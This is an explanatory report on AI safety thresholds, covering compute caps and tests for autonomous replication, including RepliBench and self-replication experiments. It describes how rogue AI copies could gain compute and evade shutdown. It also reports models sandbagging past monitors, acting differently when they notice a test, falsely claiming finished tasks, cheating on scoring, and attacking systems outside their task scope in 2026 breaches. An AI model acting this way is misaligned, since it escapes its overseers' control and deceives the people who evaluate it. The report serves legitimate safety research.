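Developers have also used compute to schedule their own safety tests, usually after adjusting it for better methods. The adjusted figure, called effective compute, is the amount of training compute that would have been needed to reach the same performance with the old methods. If a developer doubles its training compute and its new methods need half as much compute for the same result, its effective compute rises fourfold. A developer that has promised to repeat its safety tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute would then have to test the new model, even though raw compute has only doubled.

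Heim and Koessler suggest that developers can use effective compute, which adjusts training compute for algorithmic progress, to decide when to test a model. They cite safety policies from 2023 and 2024 by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as examples. Effective compute suits this purpose because algorithmic progress is the main reason a fixed compute threshold becomes less useful over time, and developers have the internal data needed to adjust for it.

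Heim and Koessler advise against writing effective compute into law. Researchers disagree about which kind of performance to measure and at what stage. If the measure is loss, effective compute has much the same weakness as ordinary compute, because a model's loss is only loosely related to the harm it could do. If the measure is a benchmark, effective compute has the benchmark's faults, and a developer can lower a model's effective compute by making the model underperform. Outsiders would also need confidential details of the developer's methods to check the figure.

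### Proposals for a cap

Supporters of a cap want to stop dangerous models from being trained, because controlling them afterwards is much harder. *The Closing Window* points out that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while only a few can run the finished model. The parameters of the top downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training also leaves many copies on different machines, and nobody yet knows how a country could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy.

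*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a cap based on compute rather than tests, so that the cap would also hold back unforeseen dangers. This "pause button" would combine limits built into chips, a global register tracking chips from factory to user, and controls on chip production and exports.

The regime in *The Closing Window* would prohibit training runs above a set amount of compute and gather all clusters above a certain size into monitored data centres. Governments would track the production of new chips and restrict research that makes training more efficient. They would also let other countries check that they were complying. People could go on using existing models, which the paper assumes are not catastrophically dangerous. Some training would remain legal, such as small runs and runs for narrow, safe purposes.

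Neither proposal sets a specific number. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* mentions two figures that are common in regulatory proposals, 10^25 FLOP for a training run and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster. A cluster of that speed, roughly 100,000 H100 chips, would reach 10^25 FLOP in about three days if it ran at 40 percent of its peak. Enforcing a cap of 10^25 FLOP would therefore require monitoring much smaller clusters as well.

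According to *The Closing Window*, a cap works only if dangerous models require large, monitored clusters and if models below the cap are not dangerous.

#### Do dangerous models need large clusters?

At present the best models need a lot of compute to train. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and a handful of factories make nearly all advanced chips. How long this concentration offers protection depends on how much compute a dangerous model needs. If it needs 10^25 FLOP, about 800 H100 chips could train one in a year at 40 percent of peak speed. Once better methods had cut the requirement tenfold, 80 chips would be enough, and after another tenfold cut, 8. At Epoch AI's best guess for the rate of progress, that would take two years.

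A developer could also link several small clusters, each of them legal. Frontier companies and smaller groups continue to publish methods for training across distant sites. *The Closing Window* suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their permitted size, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data traffic. Each of these measures makes the regime more intrusive, and a capable opponent might evade the traffic checks. Smuggled chips and secret military data centres would weaken the condition further. Whether a prohibited run is possible depends on the absolute number of untracked chips, so even a small share of a growing total could be enough.

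#### Are models below the cap safe?

Nobody knows how much compute a catastrophically dangerous model would take, so a cautious government would set the cap well below its best guess. If the guess is that a typical developer would need 10^27 FLOP, an efficient one would need roughly a sixth as much, assuming the 41-fold spread that researchers found between efficient and inefficient models is about even on both sides. Heim and Koessler suggest allowing another factor of ten or so for future improvements made after pre-training. Together these margins lower the cap to about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, less than half of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download. One year of tenfold progress in methods would lower it to 1.6 × 10^24.

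The starting guess is invented, and a higher one would leave more room. But the margins are so wide that a safe cap may have to prohibit models no more capable than those already in public use. This is why *The Closing Window* would restrict research as well as training. It expects some restrictions on research to be necessary if the pause lasts more than a few months. Governments would have to monitor researchers as well as chips, perhaps through regular interviews, and this would be much less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.

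The paper's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model makes the second condition even stricter. The definition includes models that could substantially help build a more dangerous one, and models that someone could modify to do harm. Such models might well require less training compute than models that could cause a catastrophe directly. A model below the cap might also become dangerous if its owner ran it for much longer on each problem. The paper's partial answer is that the extra computation might require a large cluster, which governments would already be monitoring.

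*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that a panel of experts keep the cap up to date using a broad set of capability tests. When a model reached a given score with less compute than any before it, the panel could lower the cap. This would correct for steady progress, but only after someone had trained the more efficient model. A sudden improvement might produce a dangerous model below the cap before the panel could act, and lowering the cap afterwards would not remove that model. The plan also assumes that unforeseen dangers grow with general ability, since the tests would measure nothing else.

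A cap that fails either condition might still delay dangerous models, and some governments might think the delay worthwhile. But they could not treat a model's low compute as proof that it was safe, and the cap would need much more reliable monitoring than a filter does. A regulator can tolerate a twofold error in a declared total if it only means that one more model escapes testing, but countries that suspect each other of secretly training a decisive weapon probably could not accept that error. *The Closing Window* takes some encouragement from the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. If countries could not trust the monitoring of chips, the paper's last resort would be to switch the chips off and let rivals inspect them, which would also end the permitted use of existing models on those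 chips.

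## Why test for autonomous replication if it is not the main threat?

A threshold on autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) applies to what a finished system can do, so better training methods don't weaken it the way they weaken a compute threshold. Some researchers consider other dangers more serious but still defend testing for ARA, because surviving without human help takes fairly ordinary skills, and a system that lacks them probably also lacks the skills to do several more dangerous things.

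### The 2023 pilot

The term autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) comes from ARC Evals, now called METR. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) warn that once a system is capable of ARA, it may become much harder to place bounds on what else it can do. Testing shows what a system can do at the time, but a system that can earn money and rebuild its own software may be able to do more a month later.

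To test for these abilities, Kinniment and colleagues built four simple agents by connecting language models to tools for acting in the world, and gave them 12 tasks. The tasks ranged from simple text retrieval to fine-tuning a language model (training an existing model further on new data), according to the survey *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023). *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) describes two that were steps towards copying: writing a program that turns a language model into an agent, and making such an agent restart whenever its computer does. Other tasks involved gaining resources, such as using a deceptive email to get a simulated student's password.

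The agents completed only the easiest tasks and made some progress on the harder ones. An agent capable of ARA should manage almost all 12, so these four fell well short. But Kinniment and colleagues expected that fine-tuning the same models could produce substantially better agents, even if the fine-tuning had nothing to do with replication. They also thought the results gave no good assurance about a next generation with, say, 100 times the effective compute, unless someone ran further tests part-way through its training. The pilot could reassure a developer about the models of its day, but at the growth rates used earlier, effective compute at the frontier rises about 27-fold a year, so a 100-fold increase takes only about 17 months.

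### Defining the threshold

The pilot showed that the agents it tested were clearly below the level of concern, but it did not establish where that level was. A researcher at ARC Evals then proposed a threshold, as a rough personal sketch and not an official standard. In this proposal, a system starts in a data centre that nobody monitors, with internet access, some money, and a copy of its own parameters and software. It meets the threshold if it can earn more than it costs to run, use the surplus to set up copies of itself with roughly the same starting resources, and plausibly survive attempts to shut it down.

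No laboratory can check whether a system would evade the police for years or accumulate billions of dollars. The proposal therefore makes four assumptions in the system's favour.

| Assumption | What the system has to do | What lasting survival might also take |
|---|---|---|
| Small-scale copying is enough | Turn one copy into a few | Finding money and computers for thousands of copies |
| Resilience need only be plausible | Hide its traces, or show that it could obtain computers in several different ways | Escaping a determined search |
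| The world changes only moderately | Cope with a few ordinary changes, such as the closure of a website it relied on | Coping with new security measures across the whole internet |
| Circumstances are favourable where a real test would be unsafe or impractical | Succeed against simulated victims or in simplified steps | Succeeding against real people and real obstacles |

As a rough guide, an ordinary change is one that might happen within a year, or that would cost society well under $1 billion to make.

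These assumptions are conservative because they make the test easier to pass. A system that passes might still fail to replicate in the real world, which would be a false alarm. Misses should be rare, because a system that can't make even a few copies under gentle conditions is unlikely to make thousands under harsh ones. The assumption about scale is the least safe of the four. A hundred copies working together might manage something that one copy can't, and although a weak system could not make a hundred copies of itself, a person could start them all at once.

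#### Tasks that nearly any capable system could do

Testing for the full threshold is expensive and depends heavily on the testers' judgment, so the proposal also lists smaller tasks with clear results. Almost every system capable of ARA should manage the easier ones, such as opening accounts with an email provider and a cloud company, creating a Bitcoin wallet, finding the current email addresses of two people who recently joined a large company, installing an older language model on a rented server, and fixing a minor bug in the system's own web-browsing tool.

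None of these tasks is strictly necessary. For example, a system could hire people to set up its servers. But it would be strange if a system that can support itself and outlast its pursuers couldn't open an email account.

Failing such a task is strong evidence, and passing it is weak evidence. Suppose testers think there is a 20 percent chance that a new system is capable of ARA. Suppose also that a capable system would pass one of the easier tasks 98 percent of the time and an incapable one 40 percent of the time. If the system fails, the chance that it is capable drops to

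(0.2 × 0.02) / (0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.8 percent.

If the system passes, the chance rises only to 38 percent. The task stops being useful when incapable systems pass it nearly as often as capable ones, because neither result then changes the testers' estimate much.

#### Borderline tasks

Many capable systems could do the harder tasks, although any one system might fail some of them. One task is to build a booking website that a client would pay a freelancer about $2,000 for. Others are to move to a new server without leaving traces, to run a language model across eight chips because it doesn't fit on one, and to fine-tune a model to handle texts twice as long. A system that can't build websites might get money through fraud instead, so failing one task is only weak evidence that a system can't replicate autonomously.

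The proposal therefore uses the proportion of tasks completed. For example, a developer might commit to not training any model that anyone could turn into an agent able to complete half of the harder tasks. If a capable system had an independent 70 percent chance of completing each of ten tasks, it would fail any particular task 30 percent of the time but complete fewer than half only about 5 percent of the time.

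The chances are probably not independent, because many of the harder tasks involve programming. A system that programs badly might fail most of them and still survive by managing hired programmers. The proposal partly accounts for this with a task in which the system must guide a human designer, but its author admits that the task would be hard to run. Failing most of the harder tasks therefore suggests that a system is below the ARA threshold, but possibly not by much, while failing several of the easier ones is strong evidence that it is far below.

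A developer using a pass mark also has to distinguish a model's ability from its test score. An early version of Anthropic's safety policy defined early signs of self-replication ability as 50 percent success across a list of tasks. Taken literally, that definition would clear a model that failed only because the testers did a poor job of bringing out its abilities.

### The case for treating ARA as a main threat

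Some researchers think ARA is dangerous in itself. Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, calls it one of his main reasons for worrying about AI. To copy itself, a system would open an account with a cloud company, pay for a virtual machine, install its parameters there and start the new copy. Segerie thinks one of the main variables is whether the system could pay for the chips it runs on. He argues that if a suitable chip costs $1 an hour and each copy can reliably earn that much, the number of copies could grow exponentially.

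A simple model shows how much depends on the margin. If each copy earns e dollars an hour and costs c to run, and setting up another copy costs s, then the population grows at a rate of

r = (e − c) / s

per hour, provided that the copies reinvest everything. With earnings of $1.10, running costs of $1 and a set-up cost of $20, the rate is 0.5 percent an hour, and the population doubles in about six days. If earnings fall to 95 cents, the copies run out of money.

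Segerie expects the population of copies to level off eventually, but he thinks it would by then be almost impossible to remove. Copies could lie dormant on personal computers, people could download the model again if its parameters were public, and a single surviving copy could start the process over. Shutting down the internet to remove them would cut off cities' food deliveries. The copies that resisted shutdown would be the ones that left descendants, so natural selection would favour self-preservation whatever goal the first copy had.

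He does not expect the first such systems to kill everyone, and he thinks people might well stop early versions that adapt poorly. He puts the chance of an irreversible, gradual loss of control at 60 percent for systems that adapt fully, which includes hiding from searches for their files. He wants a non-proliferation treaty before anyone builds one, and he is especially worried about models whose parameters anyone can download.

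This argument has a weak point in its economics. If a model can earn more than its computers cost, companies will run the same model for profit, and competition between them will push the price of its work down towards the cost of computing. An outlaw copy selling the same work would then earn little or nothing above its costs. Crime avoids this problem, because a system on stolen computers doesn't pay for them and one that commits fraud doesn't have to compete on price. Segerie's argument is therefore strongest for systems that support themselves through crime, which are also the ones the authorities have most reason to pursue.

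Natural selection might also produce a less formidable opponent than the argument suggests. It favors whatever helps a copy spread now, which could make the population persistent without making it good at long, coordinated plans. Such a population could still do a great deal of harm. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes agents that consist of a few small text files, run by freely available software that sends requests to a language model elsewhere. These agents can spread by copying the text files, which is much easier than stealing and moving the parameters of a frontier model. According to the piece, they are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence, but they will probably do the kind of harm computer viruses do, be about as hard to shut down, and perhaps evolve quickly.

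An ARA test could also miss agents that rely on language models run by others. Such an agent never has to install a model, so it could fail that part of the test and still spread. But a company that recognised the agent could cut off its access.

### Benchmark or threat model?

In the discussion of Segerie's post, one critic took the opposite view. The critic said that ARA began as a benchmark, a test whose results roughly track other, more serious dangers but that is easier to make concrete, and that people had then come to treat it as a threat model in its own right.

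The early documents only partly support this history. Kinniment and colleagues define ARA as a set of abilities without tying it to a particular disaster, which fits the idea of a benchmark. But the later proposal for a threshold starts from the threat of AI systems that make money through cybercrime or freelance work, use it to buy computers, hide from the police, and perhaps improve their own ability to design biological weapons.

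In the talk *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, Barnes proposes that evaluators first work out the most plausible ways a system could cause a catastrophe, then test for the properties it would need to do so. As long as the system lacks those properties, the evaluators consider that whole range of threat models ruled out. Under this plan, ARA could be both a threat and a requirement of several other threats, so a test for it would be useful even to someone who thought the other threats more likely.

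Later work mostly emphasises the threat. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* describes ARA as a threat model and the 12 tasks as a benchmark for it. METR (2024) itself described a "rogue replication" threat model, in which replicating agents emerge and cause harm, but it seems to have decided against building its testing around that threat. An automated summary, PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, reports that METR gave lower priority to a dedicated threshold for rogue replication and focused on adaptation and general autonomy.

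Whether the tests become obsolete depends on why they are used. If every company that rents out computers checked its customers' identities perfectly, rogue replication would be much less of a threat, and someone concerned only with that threat would have less need for the tests. They would be just as useful as a benchmark, because a model that can't fix a simple bug or navigate a website would still be unlikely to be able to hack into a bank.

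### How much danger does failing the test exclude?

A defender of the threshold replied to the critic that ARA may not be compelling as a threat on its own, but that ruling it out is a fairly natural way to rule out most of the relatively direct danger from a system. ARA is therefore a reasonable threshold for partly bounding danger, which is a stronger claim than that it correlates with danger. Direct danger here means danger from a system that pursues a harmful plan itself. The system would usually need to get resources, deal with setbacks and avoid being stopped, and ARA tests cover modest versions of those skills.

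This is an inability argument, and it covers much less of the danger from human misuse. A terrorist who wants advice on growing a pathogen has his own money, computer and laboratory. The system only needs to explain some biology well, which it could do even if it failed every task on the list.

The critic accepted that ruling out ARA rules out most of the danger, but thought this was only because ARA requires so little skill. Most people could buy computing power, while the more plausible disasters involve hacking at an expert or superhuman level. The defender thought ARA requires somewhat more skill, about that of a decent but not outstanding software engineer. The critic agreed that this was probably right, but that level is still far below a superhuman hacker's.

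For attacks that require a superhuman hacker, this gap gives testers a wide margin of safety, but it also leads to false alarms once systems cross the ARA threshold. Suppose that ARA requires a system to handle tasks that take a skilled person a day, and that the attack requires tasks that take a month, or about 21 working days. If ten times more training compute goes with tasks about four times longer, as estimated earlier, the attack needs roughly 160 times more effective compute than ARA. With effective compute growing 27-fold a year, frontier systems would spend about a year and a half above the ARA threshold before any could carry out the attack.

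During that time, regulators would need some other way to judge whether the systems were dangerous. The defender would still set the threshold low because the next bound may be much harder to establish. Once a system is capable of ARA, a moderately strong ability to improve itself or train a successor would be alarming. There are so many ways to improve an AI system that testers would struggle to show that the system couldn't use any of them.

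Even with a low bar, ARA tests can also miss some dangerous systems that act alone. A small model that could find known security flaws, break into badly protected computers and copy itself onto them might damage hospitals and factories, even if it couldn't run a business or build a website. It would be a specialist, and ARA tests mostly measure general capability. The harder tasks include creating a website that infects visitors' computers, but a system that succeeded only at that task would score well below a pass mark of one half.

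### The compute disadvantage of a system acting alone

The critic did not fear ARA itself, mainly because a rogue system would have few resources and would have to keep evading people trying to find it and shut it down. To stay relevant, it would also have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies with far less computing power. If it grew large enough to spend a lot of money, it would have to deceive law enforcement and everyone it did business with. The critic thought a superintelligent system could do all this, but one of roughly human ability probably could not.

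It is much easier for an AI system to get enough chips to run than enough to compete. One participant in the discussion made a rough calculation for a very large model of ten terabytes, split across 20 servers with eight H100 chips each. For every token, each server must send about 32 kilobytes to the next. An ordinary data-centre connection of one gigabyte a second could therefore handle some 30,000 tokens a second, or perhaps 15,000 in practice. If each copy of the system needed 50 tokens a second, the 160 chips could run 300 copies. Another participant had just rented three such servers without any identity check.

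A system that could recruit people or set up fake companies to buy chips might obtain many more. It could divide itself into dozens of groups, so that capturing one would not expose the rest. The participant who made this argument did not expect a rogue system to get even 5 percent of the world's chips, and claimed only that systems of about human ability might be difficult to shut down completely.

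Training a better model takes far more computation than running an existing one. Suppose a rogue system controls 1,000 H100s and a leading developer uses 100,000, all at 40 percent of peak speed. In a year the rogue system can perform about 1.3 × 10^25 operations and the developer about 1.3 × 10^27. On the capability scale used earlier, where GPT-5 is 1.05 units above GPT-4, a hundredfold difference in compute corresponds to about 0.77 units. With equally good methods, the rogue system's new model would trail the developer's by about three-quarters of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or some 17 months at the growth rates assumed above. To avoid falling further behind, the rogue system would have to increase its number of chips 4.5-fold every year without anyone noticing.

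Theft could narrow the gap in two ways. A system good enough at hacking might steal a leading developer's newest model instead of training its own. It might also take over computers in bulk, and some participants thought a successful thief could end up with more computing power than the companies. But the chips best suited to frontier models are valuable and concentrated in relatively few data centres, whose owners would have strong reason to switch them off and start again if they noticed an intruder. A system that took only a small share to stay hidden would again have far less computing power than the companies.

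### What changes if the laboratories slow down

Rogue systems' compute disadvantage matters less if the leading companies stop advancing. Governments might cap training, or companies might agree to pause because they found they could not trust their models. Rogue systems would not be party to the agreement. The defender worried about autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) mostly for this reason.

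In the example above, suppose the developer pauses and the rogue system continues with its 1,000 chips. It could train a model from scratch to match the paused one once its methods had become 100 times more efficient. With sixfold progress a year, that would take 2.6 years. Sixfold is probably too fast for a system with few chips for experiments, and with twofold progress it would take 6.6 years. With 10,000 chips, the same rates would give 1.3 and 3.3 years. The system might also get ahead sooner by further training a stolen copy of the paused model, which can produce large gains for little compute. It probably would not overtake the developer during a pause of a few months, but it might during a pause of several years.

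The critic replied that a world able to organise such a large slowdown could also cut off rogue systems' access to computing power. The more work these systems did, the easier they would be to detect, and their purchases of computing power would be easier to stop than their crimes. The defender agreed that this would reduce the danger but thought that cutting off rogue systems might be considerably harder than slowing the companies down. Unlike an AI company, a largely autonomous system needs no employees or known address. The defender guessed that having powerful systems at large might make a serious attempt at a slowdown 20 percent less likely to work, reducing its chance of success from 50 to 40 percent, for example.

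Nobody has evidence to check that figure. It is also unclear whether people would react firmly to rogue systems, and one participant put the chance that humanity would hunt down all autonomous AI systems at only about 60 percent. The compute disadvantage is therefore a good reason to doubt that rogue systems would overtake AI companies working at full speed, but a much weaker reason during a long pause.

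### Access that the developer provides

A system that could not survive on its own may still do harm from inside the company that built it. The participant who thought rogue systems would be hard to shut down had also suggested that a system that lacked the skills to evade shutdown could not pose a threat. The defender objected that companies may by default give their systems wide access to internal computers with few controls. The participant then narrowed the claim to systems acting independently, outside the company.

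The critic had argued more generally that while a few rogue systems were struggling to survive, people would be deliberately using millions of other models, including for sensitive work such as building better AI systems. Some of these models might also have harmful goals, and they would not have to hide from the police or pay for their own computing.

A model that writes code for its own successor might fail an ARA test because it can't open a bank account, rent a server anonymously or persuade a client to pay it. These limits would not stop it from adding a hidden flaw to the successor's training software, because the company has already given it a computer, electricity and permission to change the code. To judge that danger, testers would have to find out whether the model can write such a flaw and whether the company's reviewers would notice it.

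## What can replication tests still rule out, now that models pass many of them?

Replication tests now rule out very little about the most capable models, which pass many of the separate tasks and can sometimes complete the whole process against easy targets. The tests are still informative about small models, which make mistakes when they have to combine the steps. But even a small model's failure means little unless the testers tried hard to get the model to succeed.

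### Testing the parts

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues), a much larger set of tasks than the 12 in the 2023 pilot. *RepliBench* divides replication into four abilities and tests each one separately.

| Ability | Example of a task | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | Open an account with a cloud company, or get a fake identity past a simple check | Good at renting servers and handling cryptocurrency, but every model failed the identity check |
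| Obtaining the model's parameters | Copy them to another server despite security measures | Some success against simple security, little against realistic defences |
| Replicating onto new computers | Set up a copy that can then make further copies | Could write programs that spread, but struggled to set up reliable copies |
| Persisting there | Build a system for controlling a network of machines | Struggled to keep access |

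RepliBench contains 86 tasks in 20 groups. AISI ran them in closed environments, with simulated versions of outside services where possible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models that Black and colleagues tested, scored above 50 percent in 15 of the 20 groups, and in 9 on the hardest versions of the tasks. The score is lenient because it is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 7 percent of the time will score above 50 percent (1 − 0.93^10 ≈ 0.52). Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but that the ability could emerge soon, through progress on the remaining tasks or with human help.

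AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) tracks 11 of the 20 groups over time. The success rate rose from less than 5 percent for the best model of early 2023 to more than 60 percent for two models by summer 2025. AISI still thought models unlikely to replicate under real-world conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in sequence without being noticed. Models remained better at getting money and computers than at installing copies and keeping them running.

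### Why passing every part is not enough

AISI intends these results to support inability arguments. According to AISI's *RepliBench* announcement, a model that can't do all the component tasks probably can't replicate autonomously, but one that can may still be unable to combine them. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that a model with a perfect score would not necessarily try to replicate.

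One reason is that the chances of failure accumulate. Suppose a system must complete one step in each of the four areas and has a 7 percent chance of success per try. With ten tries per step, it has about a 50 percent chance of completing each one and a 7 percent chance of completing all four. If a single failure ends the whole effort, for example because the company notices the theft of its model, its chance of completing all four falls to about 1 in 40,000. A system can safely retry some steps, such as creating a cryptocurrency wallet, but perhaps not others.

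Failing a component of a replication test rules out replication only if replication requires that component. Every model failed RepliBench's identity check, but a system needs to pass one only if it uses an ordinary bank or a cloud company that requires it. A system that breaks into other people's computers can skip it. An open-weight model also doesn't have to steal its own parameters, since anyone can download them. Two of the main obstacles in RepliBench therefore don't apply to an open-weight model that is good at hacking.

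### Testing the whole process

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested this route from start to finish in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They told each agent to break into a particular server and install a working copy of a model there, along with the software that lets the model act as an agent. No human helped, and a run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused.

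| Model | Parameters it copied | Successful runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 12 of 36 | 33% |
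| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 | 33% |

Claude Opus 4.5 often completed individual steps of replication without completing the whole process. It gained full control of the target in all 37 runs and copied the parameters in 32, but it got a working copy in only 6. Its successor, released three months later, closed most of that gap.

In a separate experiment, Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a rented machine in Canada. The model copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy spread to Finland, and the next spread to India, all in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Qwen3.6-27B is small enough to run on a high-end consumer graphics card.

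The Claude and GPT models could not copy their own parameters, which stayed on their developers' servers. Opus 4.6's 81 percent therefore shows that it can install somebody else's model on a poorly defended computer, but not whether it could get its own parameters out of Anthropic.

The targets were also easy. Each had one simple flaw, no defences and a chip powerful enough to run the model, and the agent knew each target's address in advance. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive cybersecurity, who compares such environments to "soft jelly" and thinks the results might look far less alarming on a company network with even moderate monitoring.

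Air and colleagues think the main obstacle in the real world is probably finding suitable servers the agent can reach and break into. The number of copies grows only if each copy makes, on average, more than one successor before someone shuts it down. At a success rate of 33 percent, a copy would have to attack more than three suitable servers. At the 6 percent that Qwen3.5-122B-A10B managed on the third link of a chain, it would have to attack about 17. Time might not be the limit, since each replication took 30 to 60 minutes and companies typically take ten days to detect an intruder, according to figures Air and colleagues cite. But nobody has measured how many suitable servers such an agent could find.

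#### Small models on cheap devices

Models would have many more targets if they could spread across ordinary household electronics. Zhou and Freeman (2026) examined this possibility for Anthropic in October, in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of the nine kinds of hardware they tried. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests.

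But GLM-5.2 is far too big for a household device. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that it has 744 billion parameters and ran on a separate server throughout the test. It reached all eight simulated devices in four of five trials, but it installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on them. None of the other open-weight models in the test completed the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed it.

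For now, then, the models that can manage the whole process don't fit on cheap devices. Researchers know about this bound from replication tests, but it may not last long. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate.

The first such replicators would be slow. Anthropic's researchers ran a model across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, and got 0.39 tokens a second in total. At that speed, a 100,000-token job would take three days. But Zhou and Freeman point out that no one could switch off a population spread over household devices from a central point.

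A criminal could also supply whatever a small model lacks, such as a list of targets or a rented server for a larger model. The experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worry more about this than about systems that spread on their own initiative. A test of unaided replication doesn't bound that danger, because a model that fails it might succeed with a little help.

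### What a failed test is worth

GPT-5.1 failed all 85 runs in which it did not refuse. At 95 percent confidence, that result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3.5 percent. At that rate, an agent that made 100 independent attempts would have a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A test with no successes is therefore stronger evidence that a single attempt will fail than that a persistent attacker will.

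That calculation assumes the model performed as well as it could, which testers can't take for granted. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs. If Air and colleagues had counted refusals as failures, its success rate would have been 15 percent instead of 33, although its ability would have been the same. Refusals are weak evidence of inability, especially for open-weight models, whose users can remove the safety training.

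Performance also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out what a model can do. Much of it is the software around the model, which gives it tools and helps it keep track of a long task. AISI found that in late 2024 the best outside software raised success on SWE-bench, a programming test, by almost 40 percent over a basic set-up. Air and colleagues used general-purpose software and did not train any model for replication. In the runs with open-weight models, the agent that broke in had to start a second agent to do the copying. Many runs failed before that point, but Air and colleagues report that later failures usually came from exceeding the amount of text a model can handle at once, or from a file transfer that took too long. A determined attacker might fix these problems, so the measured success rates probably underestimate what the same models could do.

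A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI confirmed that models can do this when told to, sometimes subtly enough to evade automated monitoring. To see whether they do it without instructions, AISI ran an automated monitor over more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests. The monitor found no written reasoning that mentioned an intention to underperform, but in a few cases a model recognized that it was being tested and acted differently. This result is only moderately reassuring, because a monitor that relies on written reasoning can't detect an intention that the model never writes down.

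In RepliBench, some models noticed that the environment was a simulation and then refused to finish the task. Others claimed to have completed a task without doing anything, or left out steps that seemed unethical. In September 2026, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulated network. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model attacked software outside the scope of its task, and completed the attack in 29.2 percent of runs. AISI names awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of these results.

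A model that recognises a simulation can bias the result in either direction. It may attack more freely than it would outside the test because it thinks nothing is real, so AISI's figure could be too high. But if it stops trying in a test of ability, the test understates what it can do and makes the bound look more reliable than it is.

A small drop in the test's reliability can greatly weaken the evidence from a failure. In the earlier example, failing an easy task lowered the chance that a system was capable of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) from 20 percent to 0.8 percent, because a capable system would fail it only 2 percent of the time. If weak elicitation, refusals and recognition of the test raised that failure rate to 20 percent, the same result would lower the chance only to about 8 percent.

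### A general measure of autonomy reaches its ceiling

Testers might instead rely on a general measure of autonomy, such as METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in RepliBench, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finding where it crosses 50 percent, so METR needs enough tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon.

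METR no longer has enough long tasks. In May 2026, it reported only that the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above that level are unreliable with its current tasks. A lower bound like this can't support an argument that a model is unable to do something.

Cheating makes the measurement even less certain. METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026, ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated. Counting those runs as successes raises the estimate, and each run has a large effect when there are few long tasks.

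The higher figure is about 24 times the lower one. If horizons double every four months, that gap equals a year and a half of progress. In the earlier illustration, ARA required handling tasks that take a working day, and a serious cyberattack required handling tasks that take a month, or about 170 hours of work. By the lower figure, GPT-5.6 Sol would be slightly above the ARA threshold and far from able to carry out the attack. By the higher figure, it would be capable of both ARA and the attack.

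### Did the July 2026 breach require ARA?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of the test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, which seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring worked.

The agents needed considerable skill at hacking, which would also help a system replicate. But OpenAI had supplied the computers, started the copies and given them hacking tasks, so the agents did not have to earn money, steal their own parameters or stay hidden for months. A model that failed those parts of a replication test might have done the same damage. The breach shows that such harm can happen without most of what an ARA test measures, but it doesn't prove that a model below the ARA threshold can cause it, because these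 agents may well have been above that threshold.

Developer access played an even larger part in three incidents at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during testing. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that the models did not have to break out, because a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left the test connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, and they treated the real systems as part of the exercise. In both companies' tests, the models ran without the extra safeguards that protect the public versions.

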